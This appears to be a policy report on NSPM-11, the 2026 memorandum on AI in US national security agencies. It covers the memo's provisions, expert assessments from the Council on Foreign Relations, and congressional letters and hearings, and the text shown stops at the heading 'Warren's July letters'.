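# Congressional and expert reaction to NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum on military and intelligence AI

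## What the memo orders and the reasons given for it

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), "Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise". The memo orders the US military and intelligence agencies to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) faster, and it replaces National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Joe Biden issued in October 2024. It also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. Members of Congress, foreign-policy scholars, civil-liberties groups and defence specialists responded over the following months. They disagree about whether the changes are wise and even about what the changes are, since the text is short and leaves several key phrases undefined.

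The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has seven sections. Trump addressed it to fifteen officials, including the secretaries of state, defence and energy, the attorney general, and the directors of national intelligence, the CIA and the FBI. The memo calls the agencies concerned the "national security enterprise". Section 6 defines this as the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, any other agency that builds or runs national security systems (roughly, government computer systems that hold classified information or serve intelligence, command or weapons functions), and agencies that "otherwise serve a national security role". That last phrase is broad enough to cover parts of most large departments. The memo refers to the Pentagon throughout as the Department of War, a secondary name that the Department of Defense uses under an executive order of September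 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

### The four pillars

Section 2 divides the policy into four "pillars". Under the first, adoption, agencies must find mission areas where AI would help, eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and work closely enough with industry that their staff get the most advanced models without delay. Under adaptation, agencies start from commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers, and may customise them or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

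As part of assurance, the memo requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", terms which Section 6 defines. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one maintains its performance when circumstances vary, even outside the conditions its makers intended. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor the system and take corrective action as needed. None of the definitions requires a person to approve any particular action by the system.

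The second part is the no-disable clause. Through contract terms or other means, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The approval wording seems to apply only to modification, which would mean that a supplier may not have the ability to disable a system at all. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published the same day, has a softer version, in which no entity can "disable, degrade, or modify" such a system without prior approval. The difference matters for a company that runs a model on its own servers, because it can always switch them off. Under the strict reading, that ability is itself a problem, but under the fact sheet's version, the company only needs permission before it acts. The third part of the pillar is testing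 and evaluation, which means checking that a system works as required before and during use.

The last pillar, accountability, contains the memo's prohibitions. Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, to embed ideological bias, or to "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The scope of the surveillance ban depends on what the law and agency rules already forbid. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for compliance at every level of command.

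### The orders and their dates

Sections 3 to 5 give named officials particular jobs. Counting from June 5, the 90-day deadlines fell on September 3, 2026 and the 120-day deadlines on October 3, a Saturday. These are the orders that later drew most of the comment:

| Order | Section | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, then review it every year | 3(a) | Secretary of defence | September 3 |
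| End contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies | 3(b) | Secretary of defence, director of national intelligence, heads of other relevant agencies | None |
| Issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems | 3(c) | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | September 3 |
| Issue a classified annex | 3(d) | No official named | September 3 |
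| Review and update procurement so that new models from several vendors arrive quickly | 4(a) | Secretary of defence, director of national intelligence, heads of agencies with intelligence units | October 3 |
| Submit standard testing and evaluation methods | 5(f) | Secretary of defence (through the director of the National Security Agency) and director of national intelligence | October 3 |

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapon systems, weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and, as far as is publicly known, last revised it in January 2023. Trump gave few instructions for the new version. It must ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI deliberately and that the systems it chooses "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and it must fit the four pillars.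 He did not tell the secretary to loosen or keep any existing requirement, so predictions about whether the rewrite will weaken the directive rest on context.

The termination clause is more detailed, but its trigger is also vague. It applies when a company has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in Section 2, and the memo contains no test for how much conduct makes a pattern. The obvious candidate is a supplier that insists on keeping the power to cut off its product, since Section 2 includes the no-disable clause. In principle, the termination clause would also cover a supplier whose model an agency head judged to be ideologically biased. Agencies may end the contract for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which means the government no longer wants the contract and normally pays for work already done.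 The clause also applies to subcontractors.

Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year where national security requires the relationship, for instance for urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. The memo has no provision on renewing waivers. Small Wars Journal (2026) mistakenly listed the termination clause among the 90-day orders in its June 8 summary. The clause, Section 3(b), has no date, and the duty presumably began when Trump signed the memo.

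The governance policy in Section 3(c) replaces the one that Trump cancelled. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for those systems, writes it with the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. They should keep it as consistent as is appropriate with the rules for AI in the rest of government, such as the budget office's memorandum M-25-21. Section 3(f) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" immediately, but the replacement was not due for three months. During that gap, agencies had the statutes and any departmental policies still in force, including Directive 3000.09. Once the new guidance exists, each agency must bring its own policies into line with it and review them annually.

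Other orders attracted less attention, although they take up a good part of the text:

- Within 90 days, White House officials must draw up a plan for secure computing facilities and a test range for national security AI.
- Within 120 days, the Pentagon and other agencies must form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced models from theft. One worry is distillation, in which someone queries a model again and again in order to train a copy of it.
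- On the same timetable, agencies must set up shared exchanges for data and models, a training curriculum, a joint strategy for managing AI risks, and the beginnings of a "strategic reserve" of AI experts from outside government.

Section 6 defines "AI incident response" as the handling of malfunctions and attacks, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text. It may be used in the classified annex or left over from an earlier draft.

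### The administration's case

Trump's first reason is speed. In Section 1 he writes that previous administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption", and the White House fact sheet describes NSM-25 as an outdated document that burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports a growing view inside the White House that security agencies were too slow to adopt the best tools while the tools improved quickly. The complaint is plausible for large bureaucracies in general, but the memo and fact sheet give no evidence that it applies to NSM-25, since neither identifies a provision that held up a project.

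The case about suppliers is more concrete. Trump blames his predecessors for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on the day of the signing that buying from several vendors would "prevent single points of failure". Reuters quoted his post in a report that the Miami Herald also ran, as *US says it will speed development and use of AI*. The report includes background that the memo omits. In March the Pentagon had labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to lift its bans on using its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance in the United States. The Pentagon had been relying on Anthropic's technology in operations, including in Iran, so officials had a recent and embarrassing example of dependence. They had begun to act on it before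 the memo, since the fact sheet mentions agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks.

The same worry leads to the demand for tools that nobody outside government can switch off. Trump promises forces "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most", and a supply chain that no one can sever during a conflict. The fact sheet also gives a constitutional reason, which is that soldiers answer to a president whom the voters chose. The implied objection to a company's veto is that nobody elected the company. Critics can accept that premise and still question whether the chain of command has enough internal checks.

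The memo's remaining argument concerns rival countries, which Section 1 describes as having pressed on with military AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The memo uses the words "human oversight" only here, to criticize them. Model theft is part of the same argument. Government Executive notes that in April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation attacks on American systems.

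The administration justifies the yearly reviews by saying that rules must keep up with the technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, made much the same point in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying a policy in this field can be outdated six months after it is adopted.

### Who receives the reports

All reports with recipients named in the memo go to officials in the Executive Office of the President. Agency heads who grant a waiver from the termination clause must personally report it in writing within 30 days to the president's assistants for science and technology and for national security affairs. The testing and evaluation methods go to the science assistant and the National Cyber Director for review. The joint strategy on AI risk goes to the same two officials, as well as the national security assistant and the budget director. The governance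 policy must include its own reporting requirements, but Trump did not specify who should receive those reports.

The public text does not require any reporting to Congress, and the word "Congress" does not appear in it. The classified annex could differ. Reporting duties already in statute still apply, because Section 7 makes the whole memo subject to existing law. But the public text gives members of Congress no right to know how many companies have received waivers, or for what.

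### What a presidential memorandum can do

A presidential memorandum is a written instruction from the president to officials of the executive branch, and it has nearly the same legal force as an executive order. Both draw their authority from the Constitution or from powers Congress has given the president by statute, and officials must follow both if they are lawful. Each president names his own series of national security directives, which is why Biden's was an NSM and Trump's is an NSPM. A successor can cancel a directive with a signature, as Trump did with NSM-25.

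A presidential memorandum cannot change a statute or provide money that Congress has not appropriated, and Section 7 states both limits. It also does not bind private companies directly, so Trump applies its requirements to AI developers through the terms of their government contracts. Section 7 also states that the memo creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company that loses a contract would have to sue under some other law.

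Congress can override a memorandum by passing a conflicting statute. The leading authority is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court struck down President Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Presidents argue that some military decisions belong to them alone as commander in chief, and the exact boundary remains in dispute. Congress's authority is comparatively secure when it sets rules for procurement, testing and reporting, because the Constitution expressly gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces.

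The political obstacle is larger than the legal one, because the president can veto the statute and an override takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Members therefore often attach such rules to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Trump did veto the version for fiscal year 2021, and Congress overrode him.

The drafts for fiscal year 2027 show two ways of binding the Pentagon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee would write the review process in Directive 3000.09 into law. A secretary of defence could not then drop it by issuing a new directive. The House Armed Services Committee's draft would tell the Pentagon to revise the directive so that it also covers mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress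 Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The department would still write the rules itself. Congress can also refuse money for a purpose, or require reports that the memo does not.

### Timeline of reactions

The House Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA late on June 4, the night before Trump signed the memorandum, so the vote does not count as a reaction to it (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026).

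- **June 5:** Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.
- **June 8:** a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. On the same day Senator Elizabeth Warren sent a letter that many reports treated as a reaction to the memo, although it does not mention it.
- **June 9:** the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, in CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*; and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), in EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).
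- **June 10:** the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the NDAA.
- **June 12:** a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026).
- **July 24:** Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.
- **September:** Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.
- **By October 15:** passage of the NDAA by the full House, with the Senate version through committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

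## The Council on Foreign Relations assessments: what the memo gets right and leaves unresolved

Four days after Trump signed the memo, the Council on Foreign Relations published assessments by two of its senior fellows. Both approve of much of the memo and want Congress to act, though their concerns differ. Vinh Nguyen thinks the memo leaves open who has the authority to decide which uses of AI are lawful. Michael Horowitz is mostly content with the wording but doubts that this White House will follow it. CFR takes no institutional position on policy, so these views are the fellows' own.

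Each has worked on the policies at issue. Nguyen was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified networks. He was also the most senior cyber analyst on the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the intelligence agencies. Horowitz was a deputy assistant secretary of defence from 2022 to 2024, according to *Michael Horowitz*, a profile by WestExec, the consultancy where he is a senior advisor. He also ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, where he worked on the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09.

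The author's note on Nguyen's assessment omits another of his ties, to Anthropic. His Council on Foreign Relations biography page, *Vinh Nguyen*, lists him as a senior technical advisor to the company, and the Council already listed him as an executive advisor to it in March 2026. The note should have mentioned this because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the main example in his piece. His conclusions do not read like advocacy for the company, though. He raises no objection to the government's demand for control over the systems it buys, and he wants Congress, not a lab, to set the limits on their use.

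### Nguyen on buying AI that the government cannot build

Nguyen begins with the government's dependence on technology companies. The security agencies use computing infrastructure built by the big cloud companies and models from the leading AI labs. The US government is among the largest customers for this technology, but it did not design it, cannot replicate it and cannot easily stop using it. Nguyen reads the memo as an attempt to manage that dependence. He calls it "neither deregulation nor acceleration". That is an odd description, because the policy opens with a promise to accelerate the use of AI, and Nguyen himself says the administration's answer is faster adoption. He seems to mean that the memo requires both speed and safeguards, so agencies may not give up one to get the other.

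Nguyen calls this approach "assured intelligence", which means using the technology while building the means to trust it. The idea predates the memo. In *Assuring Intelligence*, an essay from earlier in 2026, he argued that credible checks on AI give countries a competitive advantage. His best example was aviation, where independent crash investigations and protected reporting of near misses helped make American safety standards an export that foreign airlines adopted.

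In the version Nguyen finds in the memo, the government first offers companies lucrative contracts and help with security. Under Section 4(c), that help can include threat intelligence, staff vetting, better protection for data centres and joint exercises in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. A lab that fears theft by a foreign state would have trouble buying all of that elsewhere. The penalty is the termination clause, which backs up the no-disable clause. Nguyen describes the no-disable clause in the fact sheet's softer form. The agencies also hedge by bringing in several rival suppliers quickly, so that no single company becomes a choke point.

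The penalty is weaker than it looks because of the dependence Nguyen begins with. A customer who cannot replicate a product or easily leave also loses something by cancelling the contract. Horowitz makes the same point when he asks how the United States will benefit from depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies. The NSA had already run into this problem. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reported that the agency was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos model even though the administration had moved to cancel the company's federal contracts. The memo's waivers leave room for such use.

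Buying from several vendors is a better answer. It protects the government if one vendor refuses, but not if all the leading labs object to the same use. The leverage also has to be written into the contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that officials would have to implement the policy company by company, and that she was waiting to see what the new termination power "looks like in a clause".

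### Testing by the agencies that use the systems

Nguyen writes that under the Biden framework, companies voluntarily sent their most advanced models for testing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian standards body. The memo brings testing inside the security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract. Nguyen calls the resulting standard precise and says that, in practice, a system must be secure, tested before deployment, monitored while it runs and "severable the moment it goes wrong".

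The memo is looser than Nguyen's description. It requires testing, but it does not require agencies to finish the tests before they deploy a system. "Severable" is presumably his gloss on controllability, but the memo's definition of that term calls only for "corrective action", which could mean a shutdown or a later software patch. He also includes independent evaluation in the assurance infrastructure agencies are to build, but the public text does not mention it. The text provides for standard test methods, a test range, training and research. Either Nguyen is describing what he expects the agencies to add, or he counts in-house testing as independent.

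Whether government testing counts as independent depends on whom the testers need to be independent of. Government testers do not work for the company that sells the model, which is an advantage. In *Assuring Intelligence*, Nguyen complained that vendors' benchmarks often fail to reflect the conditions in which customers use a system, and an agency with its own test range can try a model on its own missions. But the testers still work for the customer. Under Section 5(f), the secretary of defence (through the director of the NSA) and the director of national intelligence draw up the test methods, and both lead organisations that the memo orders to adopt the most advanced models "without delay". Testers may therefore have to fail a system that people in their own organisation are waiting to use.

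Nguyen's other writing gives reasons to doubt that this arrangement is independent. In his essay from before the memo, he observed that certification by the Chinese state carries little credibility with buyers in Europe and allied countries. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which he wrote with Tabassi and Duffy in July, discussed proposals for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. The paper recommended separating the people who define "safe" from those who build the testing tools and those who carry out the evaluations, with separate funding for each. Intelligence officials could use their knowledge of threats to improve the tests, but "without the government writing the tests". For the evaluations, the paper suggested pairing an institution such as RAND, which has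 long experience of classified research, with a civil-liberties organisation such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

He kept to this position over the following months. In the August podcast *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), he argued that an oversight board's make-up hardly matters if the evaluators lack secure funding, talent and a binding right of access to the models. In September, he wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that the public and American allies will not accept evaluators as independent without separate funding and guaranteed access, however good everyone's intentions.

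Nguyen has not contradicted himself, because these later proposals are about commercial models, where the main worry is that AI companies will evaluate their own work. The military also has a fair reason to keep some tests in-house, since a realistic trial of a targeting system would expose how American forces plan to fight. But the same reasoning applies to a government that both uses and tests a system. The memo lets the same few officials set the standard, run the test range and judge the results, jobs that Nguyen and his co-authors wanted to keep separate.

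Secrecy does not rule out a more independent arrangement. In October, Nguyen proposed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that a new White House task force use a national laboratory or a federally funded research centre to help decide which national security risks the industry's tests should measure. He named Sandia National Laboratories and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Both rely on federal money, but neither commands troops or runs intelligence operations. He did not suggest that they examine the military's own systems, but they probably could, and they would be more independent of the eventual user than anyone the memo requires.

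### Who draws the line on lawful use

Nguyen thinks the memo leaves unresolved who decides what is unlawful, a question that comes from the Anthropic dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. He divides the dispute in two: who controls an AI system once forces are using it, and what they may lawfully do with it. The no-disable clause gives the government control. On lawful use, the memo bans unlawful surveillance immediately but defers the weapons rules by ordering an update to Directive 3000.09. Nguyen lists four candidates for deciding what is unlawful: the lab, the executive through its own reading of the law, the courts, and Congress.

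He concludes that the line exists but that nobody has the authority to set it. That is slightly overstated, because in practice the memo leaves the authority with the executive by default. Agency lawyers will be the first to decide whether a surveillance programme is lawful, and an agency that trusts its lawyers will go ahead. A company that reads the law differently can refuse, but it risks losing its contract. The memo creates no rights that a court could enforce, so judges become involved only if somebody sues under another law, and people rarely learn that they are the targets of a secret programme. There is still no agreement outside the executive that it should have this authority.

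Nguyen argues that the authority belongs with Congress and asks members to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into statute ("domestic" is his word, not the memo's). That would help only if they also defined the conduct to be forbidden. A statute that copied the memo's ban would outlaw what is already unlawful, and the same agency lawyers would interpret it. Congress would have to rule on particular practices, such as an agency's use of AI to combine location and browsing records bought from data brokers. Nguyen does not propose a definition, and agreeing on one would take most of the effort.

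### Horowitz on continuity

In his half of the CFR article, Horowitz argues that behind the White House's rhetoric, the memo shows more continuity than change from NSM-25. As evidence, he cites its emphasis on accountability. The memo makes commanders and agency heads answerable for how their organisations use AI, and it defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which excludes software. Horowitz writes that experts from both parties have argued for years that people must remain responsible for military AI, and that the Biden memorandum was based on the same idea.

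In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz explained that when American officials promise a "human in the loop", they mean that a person is always responsible for the decision to use force, not that someone supervises the weapon until it hits. He said that nobody requires supervision of a bullet after a soldier fires it, and that in a war with China heavy jamming would often cut the link between an operator and a weapon in flight. This view of human responsibility explains how he can welcome the memo's accountability language even though the memo does not require a person to approve any particular strike.

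Horowitz pointed out in the same interview that this kind of accountability is weakened by automation bias, the tendency to trust an algorithm more than its performance warrants. A commander can be fully responsible for a list of targets without having had time to check it. Naming a responsible person makes it possible to punish someone after a bad strike, but preventing one depends more on testing and training, for which the memo mostly orders other officials to write methods and a curriculum later.

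Horowitz accepts that the memo also makes changes, but he considers some of them common sense, including the update to Directive 3000.09. People in the field already expected it, and he thinks the speed of technological change justifies it. A rewrite could also make the directive easier for the public to understand, since a document meant for officials now gets a great deal of outside scrutiny. He had much the same aim for the 2023 revision. When the Pentagon released it, he told reporters that it clarified the language and was "not a major policy change", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. He adds that everything depends on the substance of the new version, which was unknown in June.

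Horowitz's verdict of continuity deserves some weight because he helped write the Biden-era policies and knows them better than most of the memo's critics do. As a former Biden official, he also has no obvious partisan reason to go easy on Trump, although he may like to think that his own work has survived. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break" either, and that the memo emphasised the right things about testing and control. The civil-liberties group EPIC disagrees, calling the references to constitutional rights "lip service" because the memo gives agencies little information on how to protect those rights.

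This disagreement is partly about what to compare. Horowitz and Shanahan look mainly at principles, such as human responsibility and proper testing, and many of those remain in Trump's memorandum. EPIC looks for instructions that an agency would have to follow. Biden's memorandum ran to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, while Trump's six pages have room for most of the principles but not most of the procedures.

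### Sound wording and doubtful implementation

Horowitz's main reservation is about the people who will apply the memo. He says its "central credibility problem" is the gap between its words and what anyone believes about how they will be implemented. He writes that trust between the White House and Congress on AI has broken down, and that concern is growing that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules Congress sets. In his view, the White House has spent eighteen months showing that it believes executive power has no constraints. A similar memo might be received differently under an earlier or later administration.

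This makes it hard to know how much Horowitz's approval of the text means. If an accountability framework works only when the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that these people do, good wording may achieve very little. Every directive depends on the officials who carry it out, but some depend on them much more than others. A rule constrains a reluctant official better if it sets a definite test and someone outside the agency learns of breaches. The memo has few such rules. It does not define the "pattern of conduct" for which a company loses its contracts, and reports on waivers go only to the president's own assistants. So the trust problem comes partly from the drafting, and Horowitz attributes too much of it to the present White House, since officials under a more careful president would have the same latitude.

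Horowitz could reply that better drafting would have achieved little, because a president can amend his own memorandum at any time, and the length and detail of NSM-25 did not stop Trump from revoking it. On this view, it is reasonable to judge the memo as a statement of policy and look elsewhere for enforcement. That seems the fairest reading of his position, which is not an endorsement of the memo. He wrote that the accountability language would be a meaningful step *if* the administration took it seriously, and he left open whether it would.

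The same doubt applies to his remedy, because officials who may ignore the rules Congress has already set may ignore new ones too. But Congress does not have to rely entirely on the administration's good faith, because it can withhold money. A statute also gives courts and inspectors general rules to apply that a presidential memorandum does not, and it would stay in force under the next president unless Congress repealed it.

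### What they ask of Congress

Nguyen's requests are the more detailed. He wants members to put the main elements of the memo into the year's defence and intelligence bills:

- the revised rules on autonomous weapons, once the Pentagon has issued them;
- the assurance and accountability mechanisms, including the surveillance ban;
- funding for talent, computing power and independent evaluation.

The mention of intelligence bills matters because the memo also covers agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA, and Congress usually sets policy for them in a separate annual intelligence authorisation bill.

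The request about weapons is the hardest to defend. In June nobody outside the government could know what the revised rules would contain, and the Pentagon had until September 3 to issue them. The armed services committees had finished their NDAA drafts long before then, so members could have added the new rules only on the floor or in final negotiations between the two chambers. The request also conflicts in principle with Nguyen's argument that the executive should not set the limits on surveillance by itself, because it would have Congress adopt weapons rules that the executive was still writing. Presumably he expected members to read the rules first and change what they disliked.

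Codifying Directive 3000.09 would also make it harder to update. Horowitz told NOTUS that the Pentagon drafted the current version to be adaptable to new technologies. A law that froze its technical details would remove that flexibility. Congress can avoid most of this problem by making the review process compulsory and leaving the details to the Pentagon, roughly as the Senate committee's draft does.

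Nguyen's argument about funding is stronger. Under the memo, the AI test range will not exist unless Congress pays for it. In *Assuring Intelligence*, Nguyen suggested spending about $50 million to $100 million a year on independent evaluation of AI in defence, health and critical services, a tiny sum compared with the defence budget. He wanted NIST to lead on the standards behind those evaluations. If Congress gave the money to the Pentagon's own testers instead, it would be funding a larger version of what the memo already orders. In September he went further and asked Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation for the AI industry, with power to certify evaluators and enforce standards. He suggested that the Commerce Department could take responsibility for it, working with the Treasury, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

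Horowitz asked for much less on June 9, writing only that Congress should continue to pay close attention to national security uses of AI in this year's NDAA. He named no provision. Later that month he was more specific, telling NOTUS that Congress could make a difference with legislation that "enshrines the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force. He also said he was not especially worried about the update to Directive 3000.09, because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

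This is hard to reconcile with his distrust of the White House. Officers and civil servants may well do most of the drafting, but the memo assigns the update to the secretary of defence, a political appointee, and the update has to fit the president's policy. Reliability also covers only part of the risk, because a weapon that works as required can still kill people whom the law protects if its operators choose the wrong target. A law on human decisions would address that more directly, depending on how Congress wrote it. If the law used the term in Horowitz's sense, it would require a person to be responsible for every use of force, but nobody would have to approve each target that an autonomous weapon selected. Members who want that approval would have to write it into the bill.

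## What Senators Warren and Gallego demanded

Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote letters to officials and companies in the month after Trump signed the memo. Gallego was responding directly to the memo, but Warren was not, although some news coverage presented her June letter as a response.

| Date | From | To | Subject | Names the memo? | Reply due |
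|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 8 | Warren | Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee | A hearing on AI policy with administration officials | No | No date given |
| June 12 | Gallego | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | Risks of rewriting Directive 3000.09 quickly | Yes | June 26 |
| July 6 | Warren | Hegseth | Contracts with eight AI companies and military uses of AI | No | July 20 |
| July 6 | Warren | The heads of seven of those companies | The signed agreements and their limits | No | July 20 |

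### Warren's June 8 letter

Warren is the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, its most senior member from the minority party. Scott, a South Carolina Republican, had scheduled a hearing on "AI and the American Dream" for June 11. Nextgov's *Warren seeks admin leadership to testify on AI policy* reported that only industry experts were due to testify. Warren (2026) asked Scott to hold another hearing as soon as possible, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as witnesses.

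Warren wrote that data centres were raising household electricity bills, even though AI companies had promised the White House in March not to pass those costs on. She also complained that the companies were borrowing enormous sums in opaque debt markets to pay for chips and buildings. She wanted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heads the council of regulators that watches for threats to the financial system, to explain how he would prevent a crash and a bailout.

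Her complaint about Lutnick concerned chip exports. On May 31 the Commerce Department posted a notice that it would enforce a licence requirement for advanced chips sold to companies headquartered in China. Warren cited a Bloomberg report that the notice pointed to earlier loopholes that may have let firms such as Alibaba legally buy servers with Nvidia's best chips in most countries outside China.

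The remaining complaint was about an executive order on AI that Trump signed on June 2, three days before the memo. The order sets up a government review of new AI models that is voluntary for companies. Bessent had reportedly played a leading role in drafting it, and Warren wanted him to explain why he was giving the leading AI companies "a free pass at the expense of Americans' safety and security".

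Neither Warren's letter nor the press release that went with it, the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Banking Chairman Scott to Hold Additional AI Hearing* (2026), mentions NSPM-11. The most likely reason is that the committee oversees banks and export controls but not military purchases. Lutnick is not among the memo's fifteen addressees. Bessent is, but the only order that names him is to help coordinate a joint strategy on AI risk. A hearing on "President Trump's AI policies", as Warren put it, might have covered the memo, but she did not ask for that.

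The confusion between the memo and the executive order began in the press. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports on the memo, but its subheading says Warren "demands hearings on whether the rush is leaving Americans exposed", which a reader would take to mean the military's rush. The article later correctly links the "free pass" remark to the executive order. Nextgov kept the two apart, mentioning the memo only as a separate action Trump had taken the week before. The mistake was easy to make because the memo came out on a Friday and the letter on the following Monday. But the White House fact sheet on the memo lists the order as a separate action, and Klare also treats them as two directives, though he dates the memo a day late.

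The mistake matters because the "free pass" remark describes nearly the opposite of what the memo does. Warren objected on June 8 that the government demanded too little of AI companies. The memo's no-disable and termination clauses require a good deal of them. The memo's critics mostly worry about what the government will do with the technology once no supplier can refuse.

### The June 2 order and Bessent's defence

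The order is called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes its review as a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. According to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), it also tells the Treasury secretary to set up a voluntary clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

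Bessent defended the order at a Senate Finance Committee hearing on June 3, five days before Warren wrote. Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, told him at the hearing that a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system and national security at risk, and called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent replied that the only change from an earlier draft was to shorten the clearinghouse deadline from 90 days to 30. He said the order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety", and that he had brought together executives from the AI labs and the largest banks to work on that balance.

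Good relations with the labs are a reason to expect cooperation now, but they do not answer Warren's objection, which concerned what happens when a company finds cooperation inconvenient. Warner's view of the order was less harsh than his questions suggest. In the *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), released by his office, he called it a belated course correction that rehashed earlier proposals, but said it could begin to deal with the effects of new models on critical infrastructure.

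The "free pass" charge was soon out of date. On June 12, four days after Warren's letter, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. Lawfare concluded that the administration had created a licensing system in practice. In a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026) on August 4, five Democratic senators made nearly the opposite complaint to Warren's, objecting to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" that could make Chinese models look easier to obtain and more predictable. They asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy within 30 days and for a framework in statute, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office. Warren's underlying complaint still holds, because an administration that can improvise restrictions can also drop them, but companies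 could no longer simply ignore the government.

### The June 11 hearing

None of the four witnesses at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing was a serving administration official. The committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) contains Warren's opening statement and questions, which did not mention the memo or the June 2 order. She spoke about electricity prices, which she said had risen more than 16% since Trump took office, and about borrowing, jobs and chip sales to China.

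Warren spent much of her time on chips. She had invited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who declined to appear. David Feith, who served on Trump's National Security Council until 2025, told her he was "very worried" about advanced chips reaching China and endorsed three bills. One would ban exports of advanced chips to China, another would keep China from getting the equipment to make its own, and the third would help to track smuggled chips. Each has at least one Republican sponsor, and Warren asked Scott to put all three to a committee vote that month. She also asked each witness whether the government should bail out AI companies if their investments failed. Two said no, and the other two avoided a direct answer.

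It is unclear whether Scott held the additional hearing she had asked for. The committee's account of June 11 does not include a reply from him to that request.

### Warren's July letters

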